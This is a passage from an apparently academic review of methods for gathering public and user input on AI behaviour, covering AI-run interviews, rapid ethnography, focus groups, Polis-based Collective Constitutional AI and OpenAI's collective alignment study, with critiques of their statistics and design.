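Anthropic acknowledges the problem but argues that the order of the questions can't fully explain the links. If it did, the links should have been about equally strong for every topic, but they ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times the expected rate. This is reasonable evidence that the topics differ. But an order effect can be stronger for some topics than others, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order contributed. Anthropic could have measured that by asking a random half of its 80,508 participants about their concerns first.

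Another difficulty is that people gave their opinions of AI to Claude, an AI made by the company that wanted those opinions. Some may have been polite, and others may have been franker than they would be with a person. The pilot report lists this as a limitation. Comparing Claude with human interviewers, or with an interviewer that didn't identify the company, would show which effect was larger.

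Claude also sorted the answers, and the totals depend on the rules it followed. Under one rule, it counted unreliability as a concern for 27% of people. When it looked for any substantial mention of unreliability as a harm, anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37%. A developer ranking people's worries could therefore get a different order from each rule.

The risk is greater when Claude infers things nobody asked about. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to study occupation, career stage and productivity gains. Claude could infer career stage for only about half of the participants, and 42% gave no clear indication of how AI had affected their productivity. The report warns that the inferences could be wrong and recommends confirming the findings with direct survey questions.

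### From productivity to family time

Many people began the December interview by talking about productivity. The interviewer then asked what achieving this would make possible for them, and their answers often changed. For example, Anthropic describes people who wanted to automate their emails and turned out to want more time with their families. Anthropic classified 11% of participants as mainly wanting time for relationships and leisure, but this would include anyone who mentioned free time from the start, so it doesn't measure how many people changed their answer.

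On one reading, the follow-up uncovered what people really cared about. Hardly anyone values automated email for its own sake, and asking people what they want it for is an ordinary way to learn what end it serves. A worker in Colombia said that AI had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. Such a specific memory is harder to dismiss as a conventional answer.

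On the other reading, the interviewer led people to talk about family. Asking what productivity would make possible implies that productivity serves some further purpose, and few people would be embarrassed to name family as that purpose. If the interviewer had asked what greater productivity would do for their careers, some of the same people might have talked about promotion. Nisbett and Wilson would expect people to supply a plausible purpose whether or not it had motivated them.

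Both may have happened, even in the same conversation. A follow-up can remind people of something they value without showing that it matters more to them than their work. The difference affects what a developer should build. Someone who wants to leave the office early needs a usable email draft with as few questions as possible, while someone who wants to write better emails may prefer criticism that takes longer to read. Randomly varying the follow-up would help tell these cases apart, as would asking people later to choose between the two kinds of assistance.

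### What Anthropic does with the answers

Anthropic has described its use of the interviews in general terms. When it launched the tool, it said the conversations could help improve Claude's character and training process and inform the policies the company supports. It told prospective participants in the December study that it would use what it learned to improve its models and services. The report on the results says they inform how Anthropic builds Claude and reinforced the importance of existing work, and that the company is designing further research around some of the most common concerns. Anthropic also announced a follow-up study of Claude's effects on people's wellbeing.

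The web page of the company's societal impacts team is a little more specific, saying that the team's findings contribute to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements. None of these statements identifies a particular change that came from the interviews, or says that the transcripts served as preference data. Interview answers therefore seem to influence the model through the judgment of Anthropic's staff, who decide what a wish for more family time, for example, means for Claude.

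### Whether an AI can conduct the interview

In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) of Penn State object to Anthropic's description of the project as qualitative research. They argue that an AI can collect qualitative data but can't carry out qualitative inquiry. A human interviewer's background affects what people will share. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may talk more easily about debt with an interviewer who did too. Good researchers also reflect on how their own assumptions shape the conversation, and report this to their readers. In the Penn State researchers' view, Claude has no life history to draw on and works within instructions others have written. They add that Anthropic did not say what instructions produced the follow-up questions in the December study.

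Part of this criticism is a claim about what qualitative research is, which no experiment could settle. Publishing the instructions would resolve the last complaint. Researchers can test whether people say less to an AI, or say it less clearly, and several have done so.

The most extensive tests come from the London School of Economics. In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) built an interviewer from GPT-4o and told it to ask open questions, seek concrete examples and never suggest an answer. Sociology PhD students graded 20 of its transcripts on a scale where 3 meant as good as an average human expert interviewing by text chat. The mean grade was 2.95, and no transcript received a 5.

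In a second test, PhD students and recent graduates also conducted interviews. Eight other PhD students graded the transcripts without being told which kind of interviewer had produced each one.

| Type of interview | Compared with an expert using text chat | Compared with an expert face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| AI, by text | 3.2 | 2.8 |
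| Human, by text | 2.8 | 2.3 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the AI's lead over humans in text chat could be due to chance. Human interviewers did much better in person than by text, which supports the view that they interview less well when they can't see or hear the other person. But the graders read only transcripts, so they could not judge tone or rapport directly.

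In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview about asking for help with their studies, conducted by either a small AI model or one of two trained but non-expert humans. The AI asked an average of 31 questions per interview, compared with 14 for the humans, and collected about 65% more text. Answers were almost always relevant in both groups. Human interviewers got slightly more specific answers, averaging 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6 for the AI, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage as large as 0.7 points. Five of the 20 students interviewed by the AI skipped questions, while none of the other 21 did. The researchers had discarded four AI interviews from the first day because the system malfunctioned.

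Geiecke and Jaravel's largest experiment randomly assigned 466 Americans to describe what made their lives meaningful, either to the AI interviewer or in ordinary text boxes. People in the interviews wrote 460 words on average, compared with 190 in the text boxes. Two sociology PhD students compared 20 pairs of responses, matched by their rank in length, and found the interview more informative in 75% of their judgments. Of those who had talked to the AI, 43% would choose an AI for future interviews, 19% would prefer a human and the rest didn't mind. Some said they could be more honest because they didn't feel judged, which is the opposite of what Cotter and colleagues would expect, at least for these people.

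The interviews also seem to have changed what people thought. Afterwards, 52% said they could clearly identify the sources of meaning in their lives, compared with 41% of those who used the text boxes. Because participants were assigned at random, Geiecke and Jaravel attribute this difference to the interview. It may have helped people recognise values they already held, or led them to construct an account and then feel sure of it. Greater confidence fits either explanation, as it does for the people who moved from productivity to family time.

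Later choices can help separate the two. Geiecke and Jaravel cite a study by Chopra and Haaland, who used AI to interview people about why they did or didn't invest in the stock market. What people said predicted their choices in a follow-up survey eight months later, so it was more than empty talk. Researchers could study AI values in a similar way by asking people how bluntly a chatbot should correct them and, several months later, having them choose between a blunt and a gentle reply about a mistake of their own.

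## Rapid ethnography and other short field studies

An interviewer learns only what people can put into words and think worth mentioning. Someone who has used a chatbot at work for months may no longer notice that they always delete the opening paragraph of its replies. Ethnographers address this by spending time with a group, watching what its members do and often joining in. Cupit, Mackintosh and Armstrong (2018) note that ethnography has no single accepted definition, but cite one account that emphasizes observing routine behaviour in its natural setting and questioning what people there take for granted.

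Ethnography comes from anthropology. In the 1910s, Bronisław Malinowski lived in the Trobriand Islands of the western Pacific and tried to understand the islanders' point of view by taking part in their daily lives. Over a long stay, people get used to the observer, who sees crises as well as ordinary days and has time to discover mistakes in early interpretations. Health researchers value ethnography for showing "work as done rather than work as imagined", a phrase *Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (Kumpunen, 2022) quotes from earlier research. An AI developer might value it for the same reason, because what people say they do is often poor evidence of what they do.

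But a year of fieldwork is expensive, and the chatbot under study may have changed several times by the end of it.

### How fieldwork became shorter

Shorter forms of ethnography appeared in public health in the 1980s. In computing, John Hughes and colleagues at Lancaster University, who had studied air traffic controllers, described "quick and dirty" ethnography in 1994. Researchers made brief visits to give designers a general sense of a workplace before they settled on a design. As the name implies, the picture was expected to be incomplete.

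In 2000, David Millen of AT&T Labs proposed a more deliberate version, which he called rapid ethnography. It saves time with three devices:

- **Narrow focus and key informants.** The researcher chooses a few important activities before arriving, and relies on people who know the setting well or move between its groups.
- **Several ways of observing.** The researcher might bring a second observer, or ask people to explain a task while they do it, which makes it more likely that a short visit will catch unusual behaviour.
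- **Shared or computer-aided analysis.** Several people work through the notes together or with software, so that early findings can guide later visits.

Each technique has a drawback. Key informants, for example, save the researcher weeks of orientation, but the researcher may come to see the place as they do. A head nurse can explain how a ward is supposed to work, but junior staff may hide their shortcuts from her.

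### Ethnography and "implications for design"

Some critics thought designers wanted the wrong thing from ethnography, whether the fieldwork was short or long. In *Representations and Requirements*, Anderson argued in 1994 that designers had mistaken it for a way of collecting requirements, the list of things a system must do. He saw ethnography as a way of analysing and writing about a setting. The ethnographer looks for patterns behind what people do, often through unexpected comparisons. For example, Anderson compared the way people share customized software with the marriage practices of the Bororo, an indigenous people of Brazil.

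He wrote that designers need only basic social skills, time and patience to get to know users, and that doing ethnography might even get in the way. On this view, a developer who wants to know when nurses consult a chatbot can go and watch them, without calling the result ethnography.

In the 2006 conference paper *Implications for Design*, Dourish objected to human-computer interaction researchers judging fieldwork by its design recommendations. Their papers usually ended with a section called "Implications for Design", and reviewers tended to complain if it was missing. Dourish did not oppose recommendations, and he praised the Lancaster work on air traffic control for connecting fieldwork closely to design. But he argued that a study's best result might be advice not to build something, or evidence that the designers had misunderstood the problem. One study he admired found that people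 in Trinidad used the internet to keep up family ties despite mass emigration. Its main contribution was to challenge the idea that online life is separate from everyday life, and that doesn't translate into a list of features.

Dourish also argued that people adapt technology as they use it, and that designers should not treat every adaptation as a fault to fix. Suppose observers see teachers rewriting a chatbot's comments on essays to make them kinder. The rewriting may also be when teachers read the essay closely and think about the student. If the developer responded in the obvious way, by making the chatbot's drafts kinder, some teachers might send them unread, and the developer would have removed something the teachers valued.

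This objection matters more for values than for simple facts about use. A developer who reads that the staff share one login can act on that without any theory of the workplace. But to treat the rewritten comments as evidence of what teachers value, the developer needs an explanation of why the teachers rewrite them.

### What a short study can miss

Other critics accept that fieldwork can serve practical ends but doubt that it can do so quickly. Kumpunen reviews their complaints. Early rapid studies relied heavily on structured field guides, which left little room for surprises, and often interpreted their findings without theory. A short visit may not reveal changes over time or conflicts within a group, and people may behave differently because they know someone is watching. In *Rapid Ethnographies*, a defense of the approach, Vindrola-Padros concedes that researchers in a hurry may also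 depend on whoever is easiest to reach.

Vindrola-Padros argues that time in the field does not determine whether a study is ethnographic. Her definition covers studies lasting from five days to six months if they engage with social theory, examine the researchers' influence on the findings, compare several sources of data and use more than one field researcher. She also argues that findings are of little practical use if they arrive after the decision they were meant to inform.

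In one of her projects, a children's hospital wanted to know why staff were referring so few patients to a new outpatient service, and its board would decide the service's future in two months. Her team interviewed staff, observed referrals and read documents. They found several barriers, including time-consuming paperwork, and the board kept the service on condition that its leaders dealt with them. The question was narrow, and staff had little reason to hide their dislike of the paperwork. Two months might not have been enough to learn what staff believed good care was.

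Kumpunen sets similar conditions. A team should already know the topic and the setting, have training in ethnography or social theory, and choose a question narrow enough for the time available. The first condition can be hard to meet in studies of AI, because a team may know a clinic well but know little about how its staff use a chatbot introduced last month.

Defenders also point out that teams can record events in detail and check one another's interpretations. This helps with misremembered or one-sided accounts, but not with events that don't happen during the visit. Suppose a type of emergency occurs at random, about once every four weeks. A one-week study has a 78% chance of missing it, however many observers take part, compared with 22% for a six-week study. Visiting four similar sites for a week each reduces the chance to 37%, so a team can partly make up for a short stay by covering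 more places.

### What reviews of rapid studies found

In *Quick and dirty?* (2017), Vindrola-Padros and Vindrola-Padros systematically reviewed 26 articles on rapid ethnographies in health care. They concluded that the studies' findings could inform policy and practice. The main weaknesses were poor descriptions of methods, especially data analysis, and too little reflection on how the researchers had influenced the results.

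A larger review covers many kinds of rapid research, not only ethnography. In *A Systematic Review of the Methods Used in Rapid Approaches to Research*, Clark, Vera San Juan and colleagues (2025) examined 169 studies that each took six months or less. On a five-point quality scale, 71 scored 4 or 5, and 35 scored 0 or 1. In 82 studies, researchers checked their findings against other data or documents. Only 27 reported taking preliminary findings back to participants or their communities, and only four mentioned following guidelines for conducting and reporting the research.

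Clark and colleagues see this as evidence against the "quick and dirty" label, since many studies included steps to improve rigour. But they excluded another 57 studies for not describing their methods adequately, so the 169 they kept probably look better than rapid research as a whole. Vindrola-Padros, who helped write both reviews, also helped set up a research centre that promotes rapid methods.

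Neither review tested whether the studies reached correct conclusions. Researchers could test this by sending a rapid team and a long-term ethnographer to the same place and having each write up their findings without seeing the other's.

Poor reporting is easier to fix. *PREPARE guidance* (Kumpunen, Walton and colleagues, 2025) lists questions for teams to discuss, such as why they chose a rapid design and whether they included underserved communities. The project began as a reporting checklist, but the researchers made it more flexible because the early version drew too heavily on quantitative research.

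### The STELA focus groups

In *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), researchers at Google DeepMind held eight online focus groups between December 2022 and March 2023 to find out how people from marginalized groups wanted chatbots to behave. The 44 participants were American women and African American, Latino and Southeast Asian people, and each of these four groups had two sessions.

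Experts on online abuse first listed themes relevant to each group. The researchers used a language model to generate conversations on those themes, and selected ones that seemed neither clearly acceptable nor extremely toxic. Participants rated the chatbot's replies for appropriateness, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Two researchers then turned the comments into rules. For example, a comment that a reply "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgmental. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

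The result was 38 rules, which the team compared with published rules for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. The Claude rules came from an early constitution that Anthropic has since replaced. The team sorted all the rules into ten categories, placing some in more than one, and calculated each category's share of the total. The table shows seven of the categories.

| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
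|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility about what it knows | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Respect for human rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| Deference to humanity's interests | 11.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Participants' comments also showed what the broad categories meant in practice. In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot replied that someone with five years in industry no longer counted as underprivileged. One participant said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried about discouraging people from higher education. By contrast, *Desired behaviors*, a 2025 paper on the ethics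 of machine learning, quotes Anthropic researchers who chose "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria partly because they were "simple and memorable".

The percentages are weaker evidence than the comments. A category's share of the rules doesn't measure how important it is to anyone. The researchers also left out the most toxic conversations, which may have reduced the number of rules about harm. The conversations focused on stereotypes and offensive speech, so participants had more reason to ask for impartiality than to mention AI systems seeking power. The absence of rules about power-seeking doesn't show that participants were unconcerned about it. The team didn't show the same conversations to other Americans, so we can't tell from the study how far the rules reflect these communities in particular.

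STELA was not ethnography, because participants judged conversations that the researchers had prepared, and nobody observed them using a chatbot in their own lives. Many asked for links to sources, for example, but the study can't show whether they would open them. The discussions are evidence of the standards people want a chatbot to meet, with the same strengths as interviews. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that participants did not use the system or write the rules and, unlike in some public panels, did not have to reach a consensus.

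### Field studies of annotators and users

Fieldwork can also show what happens before an annotator records a judgment, which developers may know little about. *Decoding Alignment* quotes Anthropic's statement, from the release of Claude 3, that outside platforms were responsible for engaging and managing the people who worked on its data.

Milagros Miceli and colleagues spent several weeks at two image-annotation companies for a study published in 2020. They found that the priorities of clients and managers strongly shaped the labels, and that annotators largely took this for granted. A developer who analysed only the finished labels could mistake obedience to a manager for agreement among annotators. This error would be serious in a project meant to record the annotators' own values, but less so where, in Coyne's terms, annotators extend the researchers' judgment. People who compare chatbot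 replies may have more freedom than the image annotators Miceli studied.

Conversation records show developers what chatbot users typed, but field studies could also show whether those users followed the chatbot's advice, checked it with a colleague or ignored it. Examples from 2025 and 2026 of fieldwork that led to a documented change in a model's behaviour are hard to find, although companies may do such work without publishing it.

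### A week in a clinic

Suppose a developer wants to know what the staff of a small clinic value in a chatbot that drafts replies to patients' messages. Two researchers watch five nurses for five days, each observing for seven hours a day, for a total of 70 hours. By comparison, the fieldworker for *Characterizing 'Atmosphere'*, a rapid ethnography of a supervised drug consumption site in Vancouver, observed for about 200 hours over five weeks and had previously worked for the organization that ran the site. But a clinic might not agree to a longer visit. Phillips, Dwan and colleagues (2014), in *Using qualitative mixed methods to study small health care organizations*, designed a rapid method for such places because staff were short of time and saw research as peripheral to their work.

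The researchers watch the nurses send 60 replies to patients with mild symptoms. The chatbot's drafts all end with a warning to seek emergency care if the symptoms get worse, and the nurses delete it from 50 of them. The nurses might not have mentioned this pattern in an interview. The researchers can also ask about a deletion moments after it happens. One nurse says patients stop reading warnings that appear in every message. Another says the warnings prompt anxious phone calls that the clinic has no time to answer.

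The first explanation concerns patients' safety and the second the clinic's workload, and a week is probably too short to learn which matters more. The nurses may be following a habit learned from one senior colleague, in which case the 50 deletions reflect one person's judgment more than five people's. They may also edit more carefully while someone is watching. If the clinic and its patients allowed it, comparing the chatbot's drafts with the replies sent in the month before the visit would help researchers check whether being watched changed the nurses' edits.

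The week of fieldwork also can't show whether the nurses will still read the drafts closely in six months, what staff at other clinics would do, or whether patients want the warnings. It doesn't show that the nurses value brevity over caution either. They may think a warning is essential for chest pain, but no patient wrote about chest pain that week.

The developer could reasonably conclude that this clinic's nurses find a warning on every message unhelpful, and then ask them which symptoms should trigger one. It would be riskier to use the 50 edits as preference data, recording each nurse's version as better than the chatbot's. A reward model trained on that data could learn to score replies higher when they have no warning, even when the patient has chest pain.

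## Deliberative panels and public-input exercises

Observing nurses in a clinic can show a developer what suits that workplace, but a general-purpose chatbot needs rules that work for millions of people who disagree about politics, religion and sex. Some developers have therefore asked samples of the public to help write those rules, which are set out in a constitution or model specification.

Organizers of a deliberative panel or public-input exercise have to recruit people, inform them, collect their judgments, choose which judgments to use, and turn those into rules a model can follow. Errors can enter at any step, so even a representative sample can lead to a misleading summary.

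### Surveys, statement voting and deliberation

Companies use the term "public input" for exercises that differ widely in what participants do. People answer an ordinary survey alone, whereas members of a deliberative panel receive information and discuss the question before they judge it. The best-known version of such a panel is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. A representative sample of people fill in a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, talk in small moderated groups, question experts, and then answer the same questionnaire again.

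Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that the answers people give after deliberating are in a sense hypothetical. They estimate what the public would think if everybody had the same chance to learn and talk, which most people never will. For a developer who wants to know how users will react to a chatbot next month, the answers given before deliberation are a better guide. Those given afterward are more useful for deciding what rule people could defend after hearing the objections.

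Polis, an open-source voting tool, falls somewhere between a deliberative panel and a public-input exercise. Participants see short statements one at a time and click agree, disagree or pass. They can also submit statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations on many subjects and found that the median participant cast 28 votes in about four minutes. Fewer than one in ten came back for a second session.

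Participants in Polis never have to give a reason or answer one, though seeing other people's statements may make them think. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges in *Criticisms of the Methodology* a dispute over whether Polis is a tool for surveying a population or for building consensus. Participants can sometimes see results while still voting. That is a flaw in a survey, because early votes may influence later ones, but it may help a group find agreement.

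### Who took part in Collective Constitutional AI

The first well-documented attempt to train a language model on rules from the public used Polis. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organization, ran it in 2023 and described it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow them to balance it by race.

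The team admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this screen had produced more nonsense responses. The team thought the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many more people have heard of a product than have recently read about it and discussed it. The screen excludes people who pay little attention to AI, although the results will affect them too, and matching the sample on age or income doesn't correct for their absence.

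Participants received brief instructions and a page of frequently asked questions. They learned that their votes would help set rules for a chatbot, but they saw no examples of how a model might behave under a given rule. They had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own.

The researchers wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a suitable statement looked like, and based seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought the seeds probably had little effect, since 275 statements remained after moderation. However, at least nine of the 21 appear in the final public constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One of them is a rule that the model should not endorse torture, slavery or cruelty. People may sincerely support such a rule, but its presence doesn't show that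 they would have thought of it themselves.

### Moderation and the order of statements

Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes per participant. (The paper gives an average of 34, which is the number of votes per statement.) The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, and rewrote others to keep them. This step eliminated about three quarters of the statements.

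Some of these decisions depended on what the training method could do. For example, the team removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity because a constitution can't give a model that ability. This is reasonable for producing a usable document, but readers of the final constitution can't tell whether the public wanted chatbots to report crimes, a serious question about privacy and safety.

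Polis also chooses which statement each person sees next. Gelauff reconstructed the formula from the source code. For most of the period from 2018 to early 2025, it prioritized new statements, statements that separated the opinion groups, and statements that people tended to agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported had 121 times the priority of an otherwise equal statement that everyone rejected. If the modified version that Huang's team used kept this formula, unpopular statements had less chance to recover from a few early rejections.

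Huang and colleagues reported low polarization, using an index equal to 1 minus the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing. If 80% agree, 5% disagree and the rest pass, the gap is 0.75 and the index is 0.25. The median index in the study was also 0.25. They suggest that the public may share common ground on AI across partisan divides.

That may be true, but agreement is common in Polis whatever the subject. Across Gelauff's conversations, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People tend to submit statements that sound reasonable, and Schuman and Presser found that some people agree with almost anything. Few people would vote against a statement that AI should be respectful, even if they disagree about what respect requires.

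### How Polis scores consensus

To select statements, the team used a Polis measure called group-aware consensus. Polis first places participants on a two-dimensional map so that people who voted alike are close together, and then divides the map into groups. For each group, it estimates the probability that a random member would agree with the statement. The score is the product of these estimates:

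score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers the score. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses a slightly different name for the measure, explains the added numbers. They set a group's estimate at 1/2 when there are no votes and keep a handful of votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. For instance, a group in which all three voters agree gets 4/5.

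Suppose 100 people in group A and 50 in group B vote on three statements.

| Statement | Agree in A | Agree in B | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups mostly agree | 80 | 40 | 80% | 81/102 × 41/52 = 0.63 |
| A is unanimous, B is mostly opposed | 100 | 20 | 80% | 101/102 × 21/52 = 0.40 |
| Both groups strongly agree | 92 | 46 | 92% | 93/102 × 47/52 = 0.82 |

The first two statements have equal support overall, but the one that both groups accept scores higher. This protects a minority from a larger group that votes as a bloc.

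The protection is imperfect when groups differ in size. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one group has 70% of the people, the other has 30%, and a statement has 60% support overall. If 60% of each group agrees, multiplying the two shares gives a score of 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group agrees but only 43% of the larger group does, the score is 0.43. The method can therefore rank a statement that most of the larger group does not support above one that most of both groups support. This couldn't happen among the statements that Huang's team selected. They all scored about 0.72 or more, and no group's estimated agreement can be lower than the product, so each statement had estimated support of at least about 72% in both groups.

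The score also depends on how the software divides participants into groups. Huang's team found two groups, the smallest number Polis looks for, so the result doesn't show that the public is divided into two camps. The groups had 708 and 386 members, 92 more in total than the reported sample. Polis normally starts each calculation from the results of earlier ones. When Gelauff recalculated the groups in 112 conversations using only the final votes, the number of groups changed in 42.

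Missing votes make this problem worse. Participants in the Anthropic exercise cast at most about 14% of the possible votes on the 275 remaining statements, and that figure assumes every recorded vote concerned one of them. Blair and colleagues tested the effect of such low levels by hiding some of the votes in complete approval data from French election studies. When they hid more than half at random, the Polis ranking of candidates became noticeably less accurate. When they hid votes in the pattern that Polis's own ordering would produce and few votes remained, the ranking tended to run opposite to the true one.

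Their alternative divides people anew for each statement, into those who approved of it and those who didn't, and checks how much support another statement has on both sides. It averages the results over all these divisions instead of relying on a single set of groups, and its rankings remained much more stable as votes went missing. The test used elections with 12 and 16 candidates, most of whom had under 50% approval, so errors may be smaller for a list of rules that nearly everybody likes. The test is still a good reason to recalculate a public constitution with another measure before training on it.

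### From votes to a constitution

Huang and colleagues selected the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number they counted in Anthropic's constitution. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723 and the median score was 0.70, so many statements just below the cutoff had nearly as much support as those just above it. Matching the length made training less risky and the two constitutions easier to compare, but the length did not reflect how many rules the public wanted.

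Selecting for consensus also removed the hardest questions. The groups disagreed about a statement that put the common good above individual preferences and another that put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare, so neither made it into the constitution. The constitution therefore has no rule for conflicts between these values, and the researchers acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

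Next, the team merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing two responses, which is the form Constitutional AI needs. One participant had written "Never sexually harass." Moderators changed this to say that the AI should never sexually harass users. In the final version, the model has to choose the response "least likely to be viewed as sexual harassment by users." The rewriting turned an absolute ban on an action into a comparison of how users might view two responses. The team did not ask participants whether they accepted this change, though it is small and most of them probably would.

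Another principle is to choose the least scary response. When the researchers asked the trained model for a very scary story about death, it refused, while a model trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote one. The people who voted for this principle may have been thinking of a chatbot that threatens its users. They could have corrected the misunderstanding if they had seen the two replies.

The final document had 75 principles. The researchers compared it by hand with Anthropic's own constitution and found that roughly half of the concepts overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. When writing the company's constitution, Anthropic's staff had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and included principles on medical advice and power-seeking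 AI that members of the public might not think to propose in a few minutes.

### What the public constitution did to the model

The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Both scored about 72% on a test of general knowledge and 85% to 86% on school mathematics. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, with a relatively large difference on disability.

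Human raters compared the models' responses and found no clear difference in helpfulness but a small difference in harm, corresponding to one model winning about 53% of comparisons. It isn't clear which model was less harmful, because the higher score is described as harmlessness in the paper's text but labeled harmfulness in its table.

The public model's answers to questions from American opinion surveys were slightly less similar to those of every political group, by 2 to 3 percentage points. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with its principles about impartiality. Following rules that the public chose can therefore make a model's answers less like the public's.

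These tests show that it was technically possible to replace the constitution without damaging the model's abilities. They don't measure whether the model followed its new principles, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct way to measure this. The lower bias score is welcome, but it reflects the model's behaviour on one test and can't show that the 75 principles accurately represent what Americans want.

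### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI addressed the same problem by asking people to judge responses instead of rules. In earlier pilots, about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and OpenAI said in February 2025 that these pilots had led to some changes in its Model Spec. It published a further study in August.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four candidate responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Participants explained their rankings, rated criteria that OpenAI had written, and added criteria of their own. They worked alone and did not deliberate, so the exercise was a detailed survey.

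Ranking actual responses avoids the vagueness of a rule about respect or harm. But OpenAI chose the prompts in advance to cover areas where people might disagree, and wrote them with its Model Spec in mind. A participant whose main worry was that children spend too long talking to chatbots, for example, could not express it by ranking responses to prompts about political speeches and medical claims. The candidate responses also limited what people could express, although OpenAI tried to make three of the four represent different realistic opinions.

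To compare people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

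### What 80% agreement means

The 80% figure most likely refers to agreement on pairs of responses. Four responses form six pairs, so a person and the ranker would put about five of the six in the same order. Two random rankings would agree on three of the six on average, or 50%, so 80% is three fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

The true baseline may be higher. Suppose one of the four responses is obviously bad, and both the person and the ranker put it last. They then agree on the three pairs that include it, and even if they order the other responses at random, they will on average agree on half of the remaining three pairs, for a total of 75%. OpenAI tried to include several realistic opinions, which should have made such cases less common, but one can't tell from the headline figure how often they occurred.

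Disagreement among people also limits how high a ranker can score. If 70% of people prefer one response and 30% prefer the other in every pair, no single ranking can match more than 70% of their judgments. A low score on a divisive subject may therefore reflect disagreement among people, which changing the Model Spec would not fix. Comparing the ranker with the best possible single ranking would separate the effect of this disagreement from problems with the Model Spec.

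It is also uncertain how much of the agreement comes from the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had been trained on human preference data, which probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Such a model might predict what people like without being given any rules. OpenAI could test this by having the same model rank the responses with no specification, or with one that contains different principles. If agreement fell only from 80% to 77%, the result would mostly reflect the model's training and would be weak evidence that the public supports the document.

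### Which proposals OpenAI accepted

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns, suggested new wording, and kept the suggestions that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people would want the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed.

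The proposals then went through internal review. One that OpenAI adopted concerned political writing. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor's website, reproduces the old and new wording. The old text allowed general persuasive political content that didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. Under the new text, the permission covers content for a broad audience on any topic, including a specific politician or party.

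OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had considerable support, according to a summary by LLMBase, a website that covers AI models. OpenAI refused a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting, and deferred a proposal to allow erotica for consenting adults.

OpenAI has a reasonable argument for overriding participants on political targeting. Participants ranked possible replies to one prompt at a time, and a persuasive message that looks harmless alone may be dangerous when a campaign sends ten million versions of it. But then OpenAI didn't ask participants the question it had to decide. If it had explained the risk and asked whether they still wanted the change, it could have learned whether they disagreed with its policy or had not considered its purpose.

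OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals either. Instead, it relied on a model's reading of their explanations. It gives no specific reason for this, but concedes that its interpretation may not match what participants meant and that the only real test would be to ask them. Someone who preferred a reply because it was shorter might have seemed to support a principle about political neutrality, and would have had no opportunity to object.

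In a follow-up called CoVal, OpenAI used the same prompts to study the criteria behind people's rankings. Participants rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), which shows how much they care as well as what they prefer. They could also write their own criteria, but nobody else saw these. A new idea might therefore be rated by only one person, leaving its wider support unknown. Polis is good at measuring that support. OpenAI has since said it is investing in collective alignment as a way to keep people in control of how AI behaves.

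### Returning a draft to the public

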